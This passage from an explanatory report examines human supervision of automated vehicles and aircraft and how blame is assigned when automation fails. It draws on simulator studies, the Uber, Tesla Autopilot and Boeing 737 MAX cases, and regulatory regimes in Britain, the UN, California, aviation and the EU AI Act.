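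Most participants were students, and when the automation failed, it stopped completely and they had to do the task by hand. Automation that keeps following a poor instruction shows fewer signs of trouble than automation that stops, so the figures may understate how hard it was to supervise the automation in this report's other accidents.

One later test did not find the lumberjack effect in licensed professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had nuclear power crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator. With more automation, the crews' awareness of the situation improved and their handling of failures did not get measurably worse. Wickens and colleagues reply that the failures were in the plant, such as a valve that did not close, while the automated procedure system kept working. They also object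 that the awareness test measured which readings the operators thought important, not whether they knew the current values, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. These are strong reasons not to treat the study as a refutation, but they do not show that the effect holds for professionals, which Wickens and colleagues accept is still an open question.

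A larger experiment, also with students, supports the original finding. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 people control simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict and left them to decide what to do; for the other half, it resolved conflicts itself. In both groups it handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. The people who had been making the decisions resolved the missed conflicts faster. People resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they were more tired or had a heavier workload than usual, so keeping supervisors involved by giving them too much work may cancel the benefit.

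### What has worked outside the simulator

Limits and fallbacks have the longest record in real use. The Curiosity rover has a safe mode, the Boeing 737-300 changes modes automatically to protect its airspeed, and the 737 MAX returned to service with MCAS unable to overpower the pilots. Mode displays are standard in airliners, though crews can miss them. Partial correction works often enough for driverless taxi companies to depend on it every day, but they do not publish how often it fails. Waymo's requests for confirmation worked during small power cuts but failed during a large one.

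The evidence on informed consent, management by exception and the degree of automation comes almost entirely from simulators. Participants know that something is likely to happen, so they should be more alert than a crew on an uneventful night. Their failures are therefore more likely than their successes to carry over to real operations. If 30 pilots in a test often approved actions that they should have rejected, there is little reason to expect pilots to do better at the end of a long flight. A display that helps an alert volunteer, however, may not help a bored operator.

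Christiano's sampling proposal has the least evidence because it has not been tested. A taxi company could try the central part without changing how any car drives. It would have software predict what reviewers will say about recorded decisions, then compare the predictions with the reviewers' answers.

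## Who is responsible when the instructions fall short?

Most of these designs leave a person in charge of the machine. If the machine follows a poor instruction and causes an accident, that person is usually the easiest to blame, even if engineers or managers wrote the instruction years earlier.

### The nearest human

Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the operator of an automated system for behaviour the operator barely controlled. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology.

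One of Elish's main examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the Airbus A330 lost its automatic protection against stalling. A pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered. French investigators cited the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training as well as their actions, while American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

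Certification makes the problem worse. An autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot has that time and still fails, the autopilot has worked correctly by that standard, and only the pilot can be at fault. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within three seconds likewise shifted scrutiny from the design to the crew.

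Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and does not claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The public learned of them only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not see the error on their screens. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is reported immediately and they appear to have been able to prevent it.

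### A duty the supervisor accepts

Some philosophers fear "responsibility gaps", in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) thinks these gaps are rarer than they fear, because people start, supervise and manage the machines. Unpredictability alone does not excuse these people, since someone who knowingly chooses to use dangerous and unpredictable equipment can be responsible for the harm it does.

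This argument shows that somebody is responsible, but not who. In 2016 a Google test car hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. Three months later a man died when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a lorry, and Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their technology.

The case for holding the operator responsible is stronger when evidence of the danger was easy to find. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways of relying too much on a machine. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the machine without consulting readily available evidence against it, which the paper describes as plausibly negligent. In strong automation bias, the operator knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway, giving up the human judgement the job requires.

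The Royal Majesty's officers can be faulted for not comparing their two navigation systems and not acting on the lookouts' reports. The pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash are much harder to fault in this way, because their manuals did not describe MCAS. A supervisor's duty therefore depends on what the employer and the manufacturer have provided, including training, information and time.

### One conviction in Tempe

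The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had one supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

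The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The authorities said Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone. The defence said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that Vasquez was looking at a messaging program used by Uber's employees on a separate work phone. It also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving one person alone in the car.

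Uber itself faced no criminal charge. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because of a conflict of interest and found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. Polk also warned that the crash video probably did not show accurately what happened, and asked for an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

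*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. That would be a good defence for an operator who had been watching the road and had a second to react, but Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The article also classes the car as Level 3, which means a person has to take over only when asked, but Uber required its operators to watch constantly.

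Elish's argument fits this case only in part. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and needed no special knowledge to look at the road, so she had a real duty and failed in it. But Uber had made the job harder by removing the second employee and disabling the Volvo's emergency braking. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the main cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Convicting Vasquez did not require clearing Uber, because a criminal court does not have to divide a fixed amount of blame. Prosecutors probably found it easier to prove that one person looked away than to prove a crime in decisions spread across a company.

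### A third of the fault for Tesla

An American civil court divides fault by percentage. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped a phone, bent down to look for it, ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

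Tesla's instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. The car did not enforce this operational design domain (ODD), so McGee could switch Autopilot on outside it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* explains that the judge let the jury consider both this lack of enforcement and the weak checks on drivers' attention as possible design defects. When a driver ignored repeated warnings, the car disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had triggered this lockout 23 times in three months, including once on the fatal journey.

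In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, so the company owed about $243 million in all.

Who sued mattered more in this case than the percentages of fault. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee, the driver, had been the one injured and had sued Tesla, his 67% share of the fault would have barred him from recovering anything under most states' laws. A company can therefore owe $42.6 million when a design defect kills a bystander but nothing if the same defect kills a customer, so verdicts alone put little pressure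 on manufacturers to protect distracted drivers.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that a manufacturer need not make its product foolproof. The plaintiffs said that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check the driver's attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers did not expect them, and that Florida law judges a car by what was known when it was made. McGee,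 the driver, was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's functions.

The Chamber's reply is strongest on braking, because a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind. It is weaker on road limits and driver monitoring. General Motors had sold a driver-assistance system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver. Tesla already knew which roads were unsuitable, since it had listed them for its customers.

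The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut them to about $128 million. The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to blame the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

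### What prosecutors charged Boeing with

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The charge did not cover the quality of the system's instructions, including the decision to rely on one sensor and the assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. Cruise also faced a criminal charge for its false report of the San Francisco crash, but not for instructing its car to pull over.

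The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* describes the case that followed. Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct, and the department agreed to defer prosecution. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 the two sides signed a new agreement under which Boeing would pay fines and compensate families, at a total cost of $1.1 billion, and avoid prosecution.

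O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but found no authority to reject it (Claims Journal, 2025). The department had argued that a trial verdict might spare Boeing further punishment (Fortune, 2025). Families of the victims appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

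According to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, the agreement includes a $444.5 million fund for the estates of the 346 people who died, split equally at about $1.28 million each, on top of a $500 million fund from 2021. Families have also sued. In 2021 Boeing accepted sole liability for compensation over the Ethiopian crash, and in return the families gave up punitive damages, so juries in those cases decide only the amount of compensation. A third such trial was due to begin in August 2026 (Wood, 2026, *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*).

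Boeing paid for the 737 MAX crashes, and the pilots did not become the moral crumple zone, the people who absorb the blame for a system's failure, at least in court. Within a year of the first crash, investigators had shown how little the crews knew about MCAS. It was harder to establish individual responsibility inside Boeing. Prosecutors charged one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The Fifth Circuit still describes the cause of the crashes as "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS, which mentions the pilots first even though Boeing had not told them about the changes.

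### Assigning the duties in advance

Courts reach these questions years after an accident. Lawmakers can instead decide beforehand who must foresee a gap in the instructions, who must notice it during use, and who must report and repair it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in assigning responsibility for self-driving cars. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for keeping it safe and legal. The government must set safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a car needs someone on board who can take over, that "user-in-charge" is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must respond to requests to take over. A licensed operator must oversee the journey if the car doesn't need a user-in-charge.

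The Act makes it an offence for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The company must also name an individual who can be personally liable for that information. This exposes a manager to liability that, in American cases, has mostly fallen only on an operator or a corporation. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has tested it.

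A draft United Nations regulation would extend a similar approach to many more countries. It requires the manufacturer to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), submit to audits of its safety management, and monitor and report on its cars in use. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. On that timetable, it could not take effect before 2027. It would not bind the United States, which does not belong to the underlying agreement.

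California requires a company to define its cars' operational design domain (ODD) and to certify that they can obey traffic law within it, except where safety requires otherwise. The company must therefore work out when safety justifies breaking the law. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, an officer who stopped an empty car had no driver to ticket. The notice carries no fine, but it reaches the DMV, which can restrict the company's permit. Police can send a notice even when a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, but only if an officer sees it. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct them to leave or avoid it.

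Aviation regulators have the clearest rule on foreseeable human error. American and European standards for large aircraft require equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and to let the crew intervene in a way suited to the task. The equipment must also, as far as practicable, help the crew manage errors that designers can reasonably expect in service. The rule does not cover clumsy hand-flying, recklessness or malice. Europe adopted it in 2007 and the United States in 2013, long after regulators had certified the original A320 and Boeing 777.

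Another American rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and... the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld it. The two rules are compatible because the manufacturer is responsible for making an error likely and the pilot for flying the aircraft. The reporting requirement is weaker, because American manufacturers must report certain failures, malfunctions and defects, terms that describe a broken sensor better than a mode change that worked as designed.

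Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, comes closest to addressing supervision. It requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to enable people to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. However, it does not apply directly to most transport, because the Act leaves cars (including driverless ones), aircraft, trains and marine equipment to their own safety laws. The European Commission must only take the oversight requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under those laws. Article 14 does directly cover AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, which could include software that controls a city's traffic lights.

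| Regime | Who must foresee a gap | Who must notice it in use | Who must report and repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2024 Act | Authorised company | Authorised company, licensed operator and government monitors | Authorised company, with regulators able to fine or suspend it |
| UN draft regulation | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, under the approval authority |
| California's rules | Company with the permit | Company and police | Company, with the DMV able to restrict it |
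| Aviation standards | Manufacturer, including expected crew errors | Crew and airline | Airline and manufacturer report; manufacturer designs the repair, which regulators can make compulsory |
| EU AI Act, where it applies | Provider of the system | Trained people appointed by the organisation using it | Provider, with reports from the user |

All five regimes make the organisation that designs or deploys the system responsible for foresight, which is sensible because only that organisation can change the design. They differ most on who must notice a gap in the instructions. Aviation still relies on the crew, as does shipping under the MASS Code, which keeps the master responsible. The road rules mostly give the job to companies, which have the recordings but also a commercial reason to interpret them in their own favour. A notice from a police officer is useful partly because it does not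 depend on the company.

The new protections for road users cover few of the people who supervise cars today. Britain's immunity applies only when an authorised car is driving itself, so it mainly protects people who no longer have to watch the road. A test operator in Vasquez's position would not qualify, because the car would still be being tested. A driver in McGee's position would not qualify either, because a Level 2 system leaves the driver responsible throughout. The Act gives that driver a more modest protection by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it can't.
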